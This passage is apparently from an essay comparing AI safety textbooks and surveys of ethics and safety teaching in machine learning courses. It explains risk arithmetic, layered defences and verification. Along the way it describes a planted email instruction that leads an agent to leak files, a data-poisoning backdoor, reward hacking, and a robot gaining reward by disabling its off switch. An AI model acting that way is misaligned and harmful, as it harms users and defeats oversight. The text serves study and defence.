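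His argument about lone decisions is stronger. Suppose twenty research groups each consider publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing would be a mistake, and each group has a 95% chance of seeing this. If the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Nineteen groups can be right without preventing the harm, because the least cautious group decides for everyone.

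Hendrycks's discussion of malicious use also covers people who might want AI to displace humanity. One of those he quotes is Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession". Students may therefore know Sutton both as the author of their reinforcement learning textbook and as an example of a risk in their safety textbook. Discussing his opinion a few pages after a nerve gas attack seems harsh, since Sutton isn't proposing to hurt anyone, but Hendrycks's argument requires only one person with a similar view and access to a powerful enough system.

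The discussion of rogue AIs covers goals that change over time, systems that seek power, and deception. It also covers "proxy gaming", Hendrycks's name for what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking, such as a cleaning robot dumping dirt to collect it again.

The earlier textbooks barely covered AI races or organizational risks, apart from LaCroix and Prince's few pages on collective action. A student can't find either risk by inspecting a model. Each company in a race may have competent engineers and a sensible objective, and still cut its testing from six months to two because a competitor did.

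Hendrycks says that some of the scenarios are more likely than others and that some could not happen together. He wants readers to think about what could go wrong before it does. Still, Chapter 1 tells vivid stories and gives few probabilities, so a reader could easily conclude that the best-told story is the most likely. Chapter 4 partly addresses this problem.

### A risk equation about danger

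Hendrycks uses "risk" in its ordinary sense, but his first equation has the same form as the statistical risk in earlier textbooks:

Risk = the sum, over all hazards, of P(hazard) × severity(hazard)

Both are averages weighted by the probability of each outcome. A designer can estimate statistical risk from a test set, but there is no test set for AI catastrophes, so people have to judge the probability and severity of at least the worst hazards themselves.

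Hendrycks concludes from the equation that a frightening demonstration doesn't prove that the risk is high. If researchers show that a system could take over a power grid, they have learned something about severity, but they still need to find out how likely the system is to try.

He then splits risk more finely:

Risk = the sum, over all hazards, of probability × severity × exposure × vulnerability

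His example is a slippery floor. Exposure is how many people walk on it and for how long. Probability is how likely each person is to slip. Severity depends on whether the floor is carpet or marble, and vulnerability on how easily their bones break.

The same terms work for an AI agent that answers a company's e-mail. Suppose 10,000 messages a month arrive from strangers, and one in 10,000 contains a planted instruction that the agent follows by leaking every file it can open. A leak of all the company's confidential files would cost $200,000, and the agent can open half of them. The expected loss is

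10,000 × (1/10,000) × $200,000 × 0.5 = $100,000 a month

The company may be unable to make the agent better at recognising planted instructions, but it can reduce the expected loss in two ways that don't require machine learning. If it sends 90% of strangers' messages to a person, the expected loss falls to $10,000. If it also cuts the agent's access from 50% of the files to 5%, the loss falls to $1,000.

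Hendrycks connects the terms to areas of research. Robustness reduces a system's vulnerability to attack, monitoring reduces people's exposure to hazards, and control makes the system itself less hazardous. He adds "systemic safety", which means improving the world around the system, for example with better information security.

His vocabulary differs from that of the other textbooks. In Chapter 3 he puts proxy gaming under robustness, next to adversarial examples. This makes sense because a model that finds rare words to raise its score from a reward model is exploiting the reward model's errors, as the attacker exploited those of the panda classifier. His section on alignment is mainly about deception and power. He dislikes talk of "solving the alignment problem", since nobody speaks of solving the intelligence problem, and prefers to talk about making AI safer. He suggests a chance of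 existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century as a possible target.

The risk equation works badly for extinction. Hendrycks describes a common extension that divides the risk by people's ability to cope afterwards. Nobody can cope after an extinction, so the divisor is zero, and he accepts that the risk is then "astronomically large or infinite". But this makes the risk infinite whether the chance of extinction is one in a billion or one in ten. Lowering the chance from 10% to 0.01% would be a huge achievement, but it would leave the result unchanged. For extinction, it is better to drop the divisor and compare the probabilities.

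### Nines of reliability

A system's reliability p is the probability that it gets any one decision or task right. Engineers often describe high reliability by counting nines, so that 99.9% is three nines. The formula for the number of nines k is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

At 99% reliability the chance of failure is 0.01, whose logarithm is −2, so k is 2. A system that is right half the time has 0.3 nines. The average number of tasks up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − p), so each extra nine makes it ten times as long. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them with no failure is p¹⁰⁰⁰:

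| Reliability | Nines | Average tasks to first failure | Chance of no failure in 1,000 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 2 | 100 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 10,000 | 90% |
| 99.999% | 5 | 100,000 | 99% |

The systems in the first two rows would be hard to tell apart on a 100-question test, but an employer who gave each of them 1,000 invoices to pay would quickly notice the difference. Hendrycks points out that going from 0.99 to 0.9999 matters more than going from 0.4 to 0.8, although the increase looks negligible. The first change cuts the failure rate by a factor of 100, and the second by a factor of only three.

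Real tasks are often not independent. Suppose an agent books every flight correctly except those that cross the international date line, which it always gets wrong. If those trips are 0.1% of all bookings, the agent has three nines of reliability. The 37% chance of 1,000 good bookings in the table assumes that tasks are independent. With this agent, the chance is 100% for a customer who never crosses the date line and zero for one who flies between Tokyo and Los Angeles every week.

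Demonstrating high reliability also takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, an engineer needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 100,000, the engineer needs about 300,000.

Hendrycks warns that nines measure the probability of failure but not its severity. A chess program and a self-driving car could both have three nines. He also considers a system whose failure would destroy civilisation, so that its expected time to failure is roughly civilisation's expected lifespan. His target of a 0.01% risk per century is four nines per century. If the risk stayed constant, the average time to failure would be 10,000 centuries, or a million years. With three nines, it would be 100,000 years. Nobody can run 30,000 tests of this sort, so the nines can only be used here to set a goal.

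### Brakes, lifeboats and layers of defence

Hendrycks also covers how to stop a system that is already acting, which the language model textbooks mostly leave out. One of the eight design principles he lists from safety engineering is the fail-safe. In an elevator, for example, tension in the cable holds the brakes open, so they close if the cable breaks. For AI, he suggests a switch that shuts off every copy of a system, or a component that halts the system when its confidence drops too low. The second suggestion has the same weakness as the reject option, since the network that misclassified a panda as a gibbon was 99.3% confident.

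A switch is useful only if the system can't disable it. The cleaning robot, for example, had a higher expected reward if it disabled its switch. Another of Hendrycks's principles, "least privilege", helps by giving each system only the access it needs for its task, so that it has fewer ways to interfere. He also recommends separating duties, as a laboratory does when it puts different people in charge of two chemicals that explode if mixed.

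Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a critical job. Hendrycks's most unusual example is the "moral parliament", in which an AI system simulates delegates for several moral theories chosen by its designers and lets them negotiate and vote. Suppose the designers give one theory 45% of the seats and two others 30% and 25%. If only the largest group of delegates favours an extreme action, the parliament rejects it by 55 to 45, whereas a system that always followed the most plausible theory would take it.

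Hendrycks admits that some of the principles conflict. An "antifragile" system, for example, improves by learning from its failures, so it has to keep learning after release. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning on Twitter after its release in 2016, and it learned to post racist and sexist remarks. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

He also distinguishes measures that prevent accidents from measures that limit the damage. The *Titanic* had a hull divided into watertight compartments, but too few lifeboats for everyone on board. This was partly because lifeboats were meant to ferry passengers to another ship, not to hold them all at once. A company that trains its model carefully but has no plan for a leak of dangerous information would make a similar mistake.

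The last principle is to use several layers of defence. Safety engineers compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, so that an accident happens only where the holes line up. Hendrycks suggests that a layer often removes about 90% of the remaining risk and so adds one nine. His example has three layers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, giving it an "artificial conscience", and using other AI systems as watchdogs. Together they would let through

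0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

This multiplication again assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose a company builds all three layers from the same language model, and 2% of harmful attempts use a trick that fools that model every time. Each layer could still stop 90% of all attempts, but the three together would let through about 2%, which is twenty times the figure above and gives 1.7 nines instead of three. The example's first layer, training a model to refuse harmful requests, also protects only against criminals, not against a model that misbehaves without being asked to.

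Hendrycks spends about fifteen pages of the same chapter on the limits of such models and on accidents that arise from an organisation as a whole rather than from any single part. Later pages deal with rare, extreme events, including those nobody has thought of.

### Reception and use

The printed book opens with praise from three researchers. One is Yoshua Bengio, whose own 2016 textbook contains nothing on the subject in the parts searched earlier. Bengio calls this book clear-eyed about the coordination problems that societies will have to solve. The most informative endorsement is from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, who calls it the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks and recommends it "even if you disagree with some of Hendrycks' arguments". Publishers choose such quotations to sell books, so readers can learn little from them about the book's faults.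 But Barak's description of the book as a case for a position is fair for Chapter 1. Chapter 4 reads more like an ordinary engineering textbook.

*AI Safety Atlas*, a Manifund funding application for a free online textbook of the same name, makes a more critical comparison. It praises Hendrycks's coverage of safety engineering, collective action and complex systems, but says he squeezes evaluations, monitoring and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) into one subsection, and alignment and robustness into another. The contents pages partly support this. Monitoring, which includes evaluations and interpretability, gets 17 pages, but robustness and alignment have separate sections that total about 34 pages. The applicants were asking for money to write a competing book, though they describe the two as complementary.

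Hendrycks could reply that he did not aim for technical depth, and that a student who wants it can take the ML Safety course. That answer is reasonable for a reader heading into policy but less satisfactory for a computer science student, who would finish the book without having tested a model.

The Center for AI Safety first taught a free online course from the book between July and October 2024. Students spent nine weeks in small discussion groups and four on a project, at about five hours a week. Smith (2025), the centre's programme manager, wrote in a mailing list message, *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, that the course had taught more than 500 people by June 2025. The site's list of *Featured Projects* from 2025 suggests that the students' interests were as broad as the book. It includes a study of how attackers hijack groups of AI agents, a proposal for empowering insiders at AI companies,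 and an assessment of whether China will centralise its computing power.

Researchers have also used the book to test AI systems. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 1,503 questions based on the book's chapters. Each question describes a high-stakes situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action, and the misaligned action usually looks like an effective way to achieve a goal. The paper's thesis is that the way people write about AI in a model's training text can make the model more or less aligned. If so, free online textbooks about rogue AI could make future models less aligned, because those models will probably be trained on them.

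In July 2026 the online edition, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, still had the same eight chapters, followed by seven appendices. One appendix covers reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning whose textbooks discussed bad objectives the most.

### Attacks and proofs

*Machine Learning Safety* (2023), by Huang, Jin and Ruan, uses "safety" in a much narrower sense. The 321-page book has four parts, on safety properties, threats, solutions and extended solutions. It teaches readers to find weaknesses in a trained model, improve the model during training, and use formal verification. Formal verification addresses a call by Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, in a 2018 article, for ways to check a model on inputs that nobody had thought to test.

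A toy network with two inputs shows how verification can work. Suppose it computes

- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- score = b − 2a

and reports a stop sign whenever the score is above 0. For a picture with x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the score is 0.5. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, so both lie between 0.45 and 0.55. Then a is between 0 and 0.1, and b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The score can't be lower than 0.4 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.2. The network therefore reports a stop sign whatever the attacker does within that limit, and nobody had to run a single attack to find out.

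If the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0.3 − 2 × 0.2, or −0.1, and the proof fails. The network is still safe, because its lowest possible score is 0.1. The calculation combined the worst value of a with the worst value of b, but no single input produces both. Quick methods like this never pass an unsafe network, but they reject many safe ones, and the errors grow as networks get deeper. More exact methods take far more computation.

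A proof like this covers one picture and one kind of change. It can't cover a sticker on the sign unless someone describes mathematically every way a sticker could change the picture, and it doesn't show whether the car's designers chose a good objective.

Jiang, Ma and Wu (2025) take a similar approach in *Artificial Intelligence Data and Model Safety*. All three work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and they wrote the book for graduate students. Seven of its eleven chapters deal with attacks and defences. They cover corrupted data, adversarial examples, backdoors and extraction, in which someone copies a model by sending it many queries and recording the answers. Most chapter titles use "security", although the book's title uses "safety". This may be partly because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both.

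Measuring reliability by the number of nines in a network's test accuracy can miss a backdoor. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square in the corner to the training data, labelled as speed limit signs. The network learns to read ordinary signs perfectly and to misread any sign with a yellow square. Because the test set has no yellow squares, the network could pass 30,000 tests without a failure and still be under the attacker's control.

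The titles of the four parts in the 2023 Springer edition of Huang and colleagues' book and the eleven chapters in the 2025 Elsevier edition of Jiang and colleagues' book don't include the words "misuse", "control", "alignment", "catastrophe" or "existential". Either book could still contain shorter passages on these subjects.

### Estimating how often a system fails

Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford helped create a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. In Stanford's interview *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025), he says that AI researchers concentrate on building systems and have paid relatively little attention to checking them before release. He feared that people would become "prematurely dependent on these systems before they're properly understood". That worry led him to write *Algorithms for Validation* with Katz and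 colleagues. The book expands on the validation chapter in his earlier textbook on decision making. A free preview went online in 2025, and MIT Press's listing for *Algorithms for Validation* (2026) announced a 442-page hardback for November 2026.

An engineer first has to define failure. This is simple in aviation because, as Kochenderfer says, nobody wants aircraft to collide. Failure is harder to define for a chatbot, which should explain why striking flint with a knife makes a spark but not how to build a bomb.

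The next step is to look for failures in simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) distinguishes three tasks. The first, falsification, is the search for any failure. It might find a collision that happens only in a hurricane, which is a valid result but not very useful. The second is the search for the most likely failure, which might be a collision that needs only a light gust and a pilot who reacts two seconds late. The third is to estimate the total probability of failure.

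Importance sampling, described earlier, makes that estimate cheaper when failures are rare. Another method is to approach the failure in stages. Suppose two aircraft collide in one encounter in a million, so 6,000 ordinary simulations have a 99.4% chance of showing no collision. The engineer instead simulates 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 in which the aircraft came closest. Those 100 become the starting points for 1,000 new simulations, all at least as close, and the engineer again keeps the closest tenth. If the closest tenth at the sixth stage are all collisions, the estimated probability is

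0.1⁶ = one in a million

This took about 6,000 simulations and gives a rough but usable answer. However, the method depends on near misses. An engineer can use distance to judge which flights came closer to disaster, but there may be no similar measure for a chatbot that either gives out the bomb recipe or doesn't.

*Algorithms for Validation* also covers reachability, which means calculating every state a system could get into. If a robot moves at between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second, then after ten seconds it is between 9 and 11 metres from where it started, and it can't have hit a wall 12 metres away. This is the same kind of reasoning as the stop sign proof, applied to movement over time. The book later covers how to explain a system's failures and how to monitor it while it runs after release.

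All of these results depend on the simulation. Kochenderfer says there is no hard guarantee that the model hasn't missed something, and that an engineer can only build up a case for safety. He recommends starting with a limited release, as the taxi company Waymo did in San Francisco, and using what happens there to improve the simulator. That is sound advice for taxis, but it would not work for a hazard that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

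### The AI Safety Atlas

Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI Safety Atlas* at the French Center for AI Safety, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In an earlier proposal on Manifund, they complained that AI safety courses relied on links to blog posts and papers that varied in style and technical level. The Atlas replaces these with a continuous text of nine chapters and over 600 pages.

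The first four chapters of Grey and colleagues' textbook cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. It divides risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treats competition between companies as making all three worse. Hendrycks treats competition as a source of catastrophe in its own right. This difference affects what a student would try to fix first, because competition that only worsens other risks does little harm if those risks are small.

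The other five chapters are technical and fill some of the gaps in the textbooks from earlier sections. The Atlas has a chapter on how to supervise a system whose work people can't easily check, a subject Sutton and Barto say little about. One proposal is to break a hard task into pieces that a person can judge. Another is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's mistakes to a human judge. Researchers can test these ideas now with "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts answer, say, medical questions with a model's help and doctors then check their answers.

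Grey and colleagues' chapter on generalisation covers the case in which a model learns a goal of its own and behaves well in training because that serves the goal. LaCroix and Prince's broad definition of inner alignment makes this case easy to miss. Grey and colleagues distinguish it from overfitting, because a model with the wrong goal may pursue that goal capably on new data.

The chapter on evaluations separates tests of what a model can do, such as help with a weapon, from tests of what it tends to do when left alone. Control evaluations measure whether safeguards would hold if the model tried to get around them. The distinction between capability and tendency would improve Hendrycks's risk equation, where the two correspond roughly to severity and probability.

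By early 2025 more than 400 students had used the Atlas, including about 100 a year at two French universities, ENS Ulm and Saclay. Readers gave its newer chapters an average of 4.2 out of 5 and its older ones 3.7. The authors were aiming for 4.5 and had begun to use AI tools to keep up with the literature. Another free online book, *AI Safety & Security*, has a section for results from the past year, and these move into the main chapters as they age.

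### How much machine learning and how much catastrophe

| Book | Machine learning | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks | One chapter, without mathematics | Chapter 1, and the reason for most of the others |
| Huang and colleagues | Attacks, training methods and verification | No part title |
| Jiang and colleagues | One chapter of basics, then attacks and defences | No chapter title |
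| Kochenderfer and colleagues | Methods for testing a finished system | Not a stated topic in the publisher's description |
| Grey and colleagues | Technical chapters on rewards, generalisation and interpretability | One chapter, and the reason for most of the others |

These books use the most exact mathematics for the smallest harms. Huang and colleagues teach methods that can prove something about a single picture of a stop sign, and Kochenderfer and colleagues can estimate the chance of a collision between two aircraft. Hendrycks writes about the end of civilisation using an equation that he says is not meant to be rigorous. Part of the reason is that engineers know what a collision is and have records of many flights, while nobody has comparable data on AI systems that seek power.

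*AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, apparently an early version of a chapter in the Atlas, contrasts a model's speed, which anyone can measure, with its truthfulness, which is much harder to monitor. It warns that people who work on safety without clear feedback may get an illusion of understanding and, with it, an illusion of control.

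## What surveys of courses and textbooks have counted

Reading individual textbooks shows what their authors wrote, but not how common their choices are. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure this, but most counted courses instead of books, and most counted "ethics", which in their categories often means bias and privacy. Only one group gives a separate figure for anything called safety.

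### Ten introductions

*Analysis of Motivations in Machine Learning Textbooks* (Malik, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten introductory textbooks dated from 1997 to 2025. The researchers searched Google and chose books that are free online and cover regression. They read only the introductions because they were studying how textbook authors motivate students. The paper identifies the books only by number.

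Malik and colleagues labelled passages with 14 codes, none of which was for harm, safety or misuse. The codes were: learning goals, machine learning topics, limitations, applications, current successes, field-wide problems, future trends, overlap with other disciplines, analogies, humour, curiosity prompts, reassurance, challenge invitations and instructor presence.

They give each book's rate for each code, in passages per 1,000 words. Averaging the ten rates, with every book counting equally, gives:

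| Code | Introductions that have it | Average rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning topics | 10 | 5.1 |
| Current successes | 10 | 2.8 |
| Field-wide problems | 9 | 1.1 |
| Future trends | 6 | 0.6 |
| Limitations of particular methods | 3 | 0.2 |

"Field-wide problems", the closest code to safety, appears in nine introductions out of ten, but it covers any difficulty larger than a single method, such as bias, generalisation or reproducibility. Malik and colleagues' main example is the difficulty of putting people's tacit knowledge into a form that computers could process, which made AI hard to build but didn't endanger anyone. One book from 2016, with a rate of 4.6, also supplies 40% of the total.

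The figures for future trends are even more uneven. The 1997 book has 4.7 passages per 1,000 words, and no other book has more than 0.5. That includes the four most recent books, published from 2023 to 2025, even though they came out after ChatGPT. A single book from 1997 is weak evidence that authors now write less about the future of AI.

The study can't show whether any of the ten books discusses safety. Malik and colleagues settled their codes early and merged any new ones that came up in later books into existing codes. They would therefore have put a warning about badly chosen objectives under "field-wide problems" or "limitations", along with remarks about reproducibility. When one 2025 book asked whether AI could transcend its current capabilities, they labelled the question a curiosity prompt. Any study of introductions would also miss a discussion of safety that an author leaves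 to the last section, as Sutton and Barto did.

### How many courses include ethics

Saltz, Skirpan and colleagues examined syllabi from computing programmes in *Integrating ethics within machine learning courses* (2019) and concluded that ethics is not often part of core technical courses in machine learning. Later papers report different counts from that study. *More Than "If Time Allows"* (Garrett, Beard and Fiesler, 2020) reports that 36 of 186 courses at 20 leading US computer science departments mentioned an ethics-related topic. Beard and Fiesler also worked on the 2019 study, so they should know its data. *Conveying the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in K–12 and Academia* (Tschoppe, Katsarov and colleagues, 2025) gives 22 of 186, or 12%. Both figures can be right, because the 36 include courses wholly about ethics and the 22 are technical courses.

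Two later surveys are larger. *AI Ethics Education in India* (Mittal, Parthasarathy and Joshi, 2025) collected syllabi from India's top 100 engineering institutions. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (Aljedaani and Parthasarathy, 2026) did the same for top US universities.

| Survey | Courses examined | With ethics content | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saltz and colleagues | 186 in AI, machine learning and data science, US | 36 | 19% |
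| Mittal and colleagues | 3,395 in computing, India | 75 | 2.2% |
| Aljedaani and Parthasarathy | 955 related to AI, US | 83 | 8.7% |

The figures in this table don't support a ranking, because the Indian survey covers computer science as a whole and most of its courses may have had no reason to mention AI. If one in ten of its courses were about AI, and those included all 75, the share of AI courses would be 22%, higher than either US figure.

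The two US surveys probably used different criteria for ethics content, so their figures are not a trend either. The share of courses with such content appears to halve between 2019 and 2026, which would be strange at a time when universities were adding courses on the subject. Saltz's group "erred on the side of inclusivity", as Garrett and colleagues report, and accepted a bare mention in a course description.

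All three surveys could count only syllabi that someone had put online, and fewer than half of the Indian institutions had done so. Counting syllabi can also miss discussions that a course includes but its syllabus doesn't mention.

The surveys are more consistent on how little time courses spend on ethics. Of the 75 Indian courses, about 45 gave it one session, 15 gave it two, 10 gave it a week and 5 were entirely about it. Most of the US courses in the 2026 survey also gave it one or two sessions. In the technical courses that Garrett and colleagues examined, ethics usually came in the last two classes, and one instructor planned to discuss it only "if time allows". Prince's textbook also leaves ethics to its final chapter.

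### What they counted as ethics

None of these totals measures safety teaching, and they may overstate or understate it. A survey may count a course because of one class on privacy, but omit a course that spends two weeks on adversarial examples because its instructor thinks of them as a technical topic and never uses the word "ethics".

Breaking the totals down by topic helps a little. Garrett and colleagues did this for 31 courses devoted to AI ethics at 22 US universities, sorting what they found into eight categories:

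| Category | Share of the 31 courses |
| --- | --- |
| Bias | 87% |
| Automation and robots | 71% |
| Law and policy | 55% |
| Philosophy and morality | 45% |
| Consequences of algorithms | 45% |
| Privacy | 32% |
| Future of AI | 26% |
| History of AI | 19% |

Catastrophic risk appears under several topics in these courses. The existential threat from AI is under philosophy, along with human dignity and the meaning of life. Superintelligence is under the future of AI, with the future of jobs. Autonomous weapons are under automation, with self-driving trucks. Philosophy accounts for 14 courses and the future of AI for 8, so anywhere from a few to 22 courses might have covered extinction or superintelligence.

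Garrett and colleagues also examined 20 technical courses that included some ethics. Bias, fairness and privacy were by far the most common topics in these courses, often in mathematical form. Three of the courses taught differential privacy, a way of limiting what a trained model can reveal about the people in its data. To find gaps, Garrett and colleagues compared all 51 courses with published guidelines on AI ethics. They named accessibility, the lack of diversity among AI workers, and the environment as gaps, but not control or catastrophic risk.

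Javed, Nasir and colleagues (2022), in *Get out of the BAG! Silos in AI Ethics Education*, used an algorithm to derive categories from 166 English-language syllabi, 116 of them from North America. The method, topic modelling, treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities, and a syllabus as a mixture of topics. It searches for the lists that best explain which words occur together. If "moral", "robot" and "philosophy" often appear in the same syllabi, they will probably end up on the same list. The algorithm doesn't name the lists, so two experts named each one after looking at its most probable words.

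The algorithm found ten topics. Five were about running a course, with words such as "grade", "email" and "plagiarism". The experts labelled the other five as media and society, philosophy, responsibility, data security, and applications. None was about safety, but this method would probably have missed safety even if a few courses taught it. If 8 of the 166 courses spent one week out of 13 on superintelligence, that would be 8 weeks out of 2,158, or about 0.4% of the teaching, which is probably too little to produce one of only ten topics. Javed and colleagues suggest that the word "robot" on the philosophy list may reflect worries about machines superior to humans. It may also reflect the use of robots in elderly care or war.

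Javed and colleagues found that computer science departments ran 71 of the courses, humanities departments 62, and law departments 5, and that two or more departments together ran 28. Humanities courses gave the most space to media and society, while the few law courses concentrated on data security. Javed and colleagues criticise these divisions as silos. But the divisions also mean that an author who left ethics out of a machine learning textbook because someone else would teach it was often correct. A count of syllabi can't show whether the same students took both kinds of course.

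Only Mittal and colleagues report a separate figure for safety. Of their 75 courses, 12 (16%) covered "AI safety and robustness". That is about one in 280 of all the courses they examined. The topic includes adversarial robustness, reliability, reinforcement learning that avoids damage during training, and new risks from language models. Most of this is robustness in the sense used for the textbooks above, and a little is control.

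Another category, concerns specific to generative AI, includes 8 courses and combines misaligned values with misinformation and planted instructions. So even this category gives no figure for control or catastrophic risk.

The Indian figures also suggest that ethics coverage is not always about bias. Privacy and law came first, at 42%. Bias was at 18%, two percentage points ahead of safety and robustness, a difference of one or two syllabi among the 75 courses.

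### The books on the reading lists

Two of the surveys recorded which books the courses use. Mittal and colleagues found that over 90% of the 75 courses they surveyed listed no material on AI ethics. The syllabi listed ordinary technical textbooks, such as Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* and the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*.

This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that the contents of technical textbooks matter. An instructor with one session to fill and no other reading to hand will naturally look in the book the students already own. Russell and Norvig discuss the ethics and risks of AI. Bishop covers the loss matrix and the reject option, and the instructor would have to supply the rest. Mittal and colleagues call for new textbooks and teaching guides, and point out that teaching about accessibility in computing spread once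 it had its own books. None of the 75 syllabi described an assessment on ethics, which gives students a reason to skip whatever reading there is.

Courses devoted to the subject assign books, but seldom the same ones. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) studied 24 syllabi from 16 US institutions in *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*. Four courses used Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book for general readers, as their main text, more than used any other book. Three used *Fairness and Machine Learning*, and two used Varshney's *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

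Andrews and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to help analyze the syllabi. With a simple prompt it counted more syllabi than they had given it, so they hand-checked the counts they reported. Their sample is too small to show which books are popular nationally. But the most popular book on fairness appeared in a sixth of the courses, which shows that by 2025 no book on fairness had the standing that Bishop or Sutton and Barto have in their own subjects.

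### What safety courses assign

Courses on AI safety itself are too new to appear in the older surveys. *About This Course* (2024) says that an alignment course taught in early 2024 was, to the instructor's knowledge, the fifth time a major university had offered the subject as a regular course. All but one of the others had started in the previous six months. Many of the basic ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that were hard to absorb or evaluate, so the course used research papers where it could.

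Boaz Barak, who had recommended Hendrycks's textbook to readers, taught Harvard's first AI safety course in the autumn of 2025. The course page, Barak's *CS 2881R* (2025), lists no textbook, but the prerequisites are things a textbook would teach. Students need to know the difference between empirical and population loss (the training average and the statistical risk in the papaya example) and how to train a basic neural network.

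The 13 lectures touch on all four concerns, with one lecture on attacks and jailbreaks, one on content policies, one on deception and reward hacking, and one on military uses, including the risk of escalation. Each week a group of students presents an experiment, such as one showing how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives can lead a model to lie.

The page lists 35 readings and other resources for three of the lectures. All the dated ones are from 2017 or later, and about a third are from 2024 or 2025. This suggests that a textbook would struggle to keep up, because a printed book that took two years to write and publish would have missed the resources from 2024 and 2025.

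Relying on papers has a drawback, though. All five of the required readings on how companies train language models come from AI companies: two from OpenAI, two from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic. Barak also works at OpenAI, which the page discloses as a potential conflict of interest, and several of the guest lecturers work at AI companies. People at these companies know the methods best, but a textbook author with no stake in the companies would have more freedom to say which methods work badly.

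Other universities differ in whether they name a textbook. Niekum (2026), in *CS 690S*, told students on an alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that there would be no textbook. Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026) lists the course again for the autumn. Students in CIS 7000, a graduate seminar at the University of Pennsylvania, read and discuss research. SNF Paideia's *Algorithmic Justice*, which describes the seminar on a Penn programme's site, lists fairness, bias, design justice and representation in computer science, but none of the four concerns. The seminar probably should not be counted in a survey of safety teaching, though a survey of ethics teaching would include it.

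The exception is *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a 2026–27 graduate course from Fields Academy at the Fields Institute in Toronto. It includes a week on mathematical models of agents that seek power or accept correction. The course suggests Hendrycks's textbook, although the book's chapter on machine learning has no mathematics. The course page also points students to another curriculum and to lecture notes from courses at Toronto, Cornell and Harvard.

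## Why technical textbooks leave out catastrophic risk, and whether they should

Few machine learning students will take a whole course on AI safety like Barak's. For the rest, the textbook in their main technical course may be the only place they could encounter catastrophic risk, and textbooks usually give the subject a sentence or nothing. Why authors leave it out is a separate question from whether they should, because they could be making a sensible choice for a poor reason.

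### Possible reasons for the silence

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, looked for reasons why technical researchers had written so little about the risk of human extinction from AI. At the time, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it explicitly and at length. They suggest that:

- existential safety involves so many people, living and future, that a single researcher can hardly pursue it;
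- computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their technologies might do;
- most of the relevant work also helps with smaller problems, so researchers explain it with those more concrete examples;
- the idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational news reports put some academics off.

Critch and Krueger don't test these suggestions and had research papers in mind more than textbooks, but most of the suggestions fit textbooks too. Bishop's 2006 introduction presents face detection but doesn't discuss who installed the camera. Zhang and colleagues joke about AI burning its creators' coffee, and Jurafsky and Martin introduce harmful text with a quotation from a film about a murderous computer. The suggestion that existential safety is hard to pursue alone fits least well, since a textbook author only has to describe the problem.

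Disbelief isn't on the list, though some authors surely had doubts. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NIPS in 2015 about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. So by 2016, a textbook author couldn't assume that colleagues dismissed catastrophic risk.

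### What the examples teach

The way textbooks teach may also make some dangers harder to notice. Amoore, Campolo and colleagues, social scientists and humanities scholars at Durham University, argue in *Machine learning, meaning making* (2023) that a machine learning textbook builds a view of the world as well as explaining methods. Their main example is the 2021 edition of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python*.

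In one of Chollet's exercises, readers train a network on pictures of handwritten digits after shuffling the labels, so that a picture of a five may have the label "three". The network learns the wrong labels anyway. Chollet explains that networks can nonetheless generalise because real data have structure. A slightly altered five is usually still a five, so a network can fill in the gaps between its examples.

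Amoore and colleagues compare such exercises to fables, general stories whose moral readers apply to their own problems. They take the moral of this one to be that a model can fit anything, and they worry that officials will apply it to welfare systems or pandemics. But the exercise supports the opposite moral equally well, because a network trained on random labels can be right about only 10% of new pictures, and a student who checks this will learn that a perfect fit can be worthless. Amoore and colleagues chose passages because they were surprising, not because they were representative, and didn't study what students learned from them.

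Amoore and colleagues don't discuss catastrophic risk, but their general point is still useful. A student who spends hundreds of pages turning problems into inputs, labels and losses gets good at noticing problems that fit that form, and a race between companies to release a model doesn't seem to fit it. Social scientists might complain about what is missing, but they are rarely among a textbook's intended readers. Amoore and colleagues fear that such critics end up "cleaning up the ethics issues after the event".

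### Is it too speculative?

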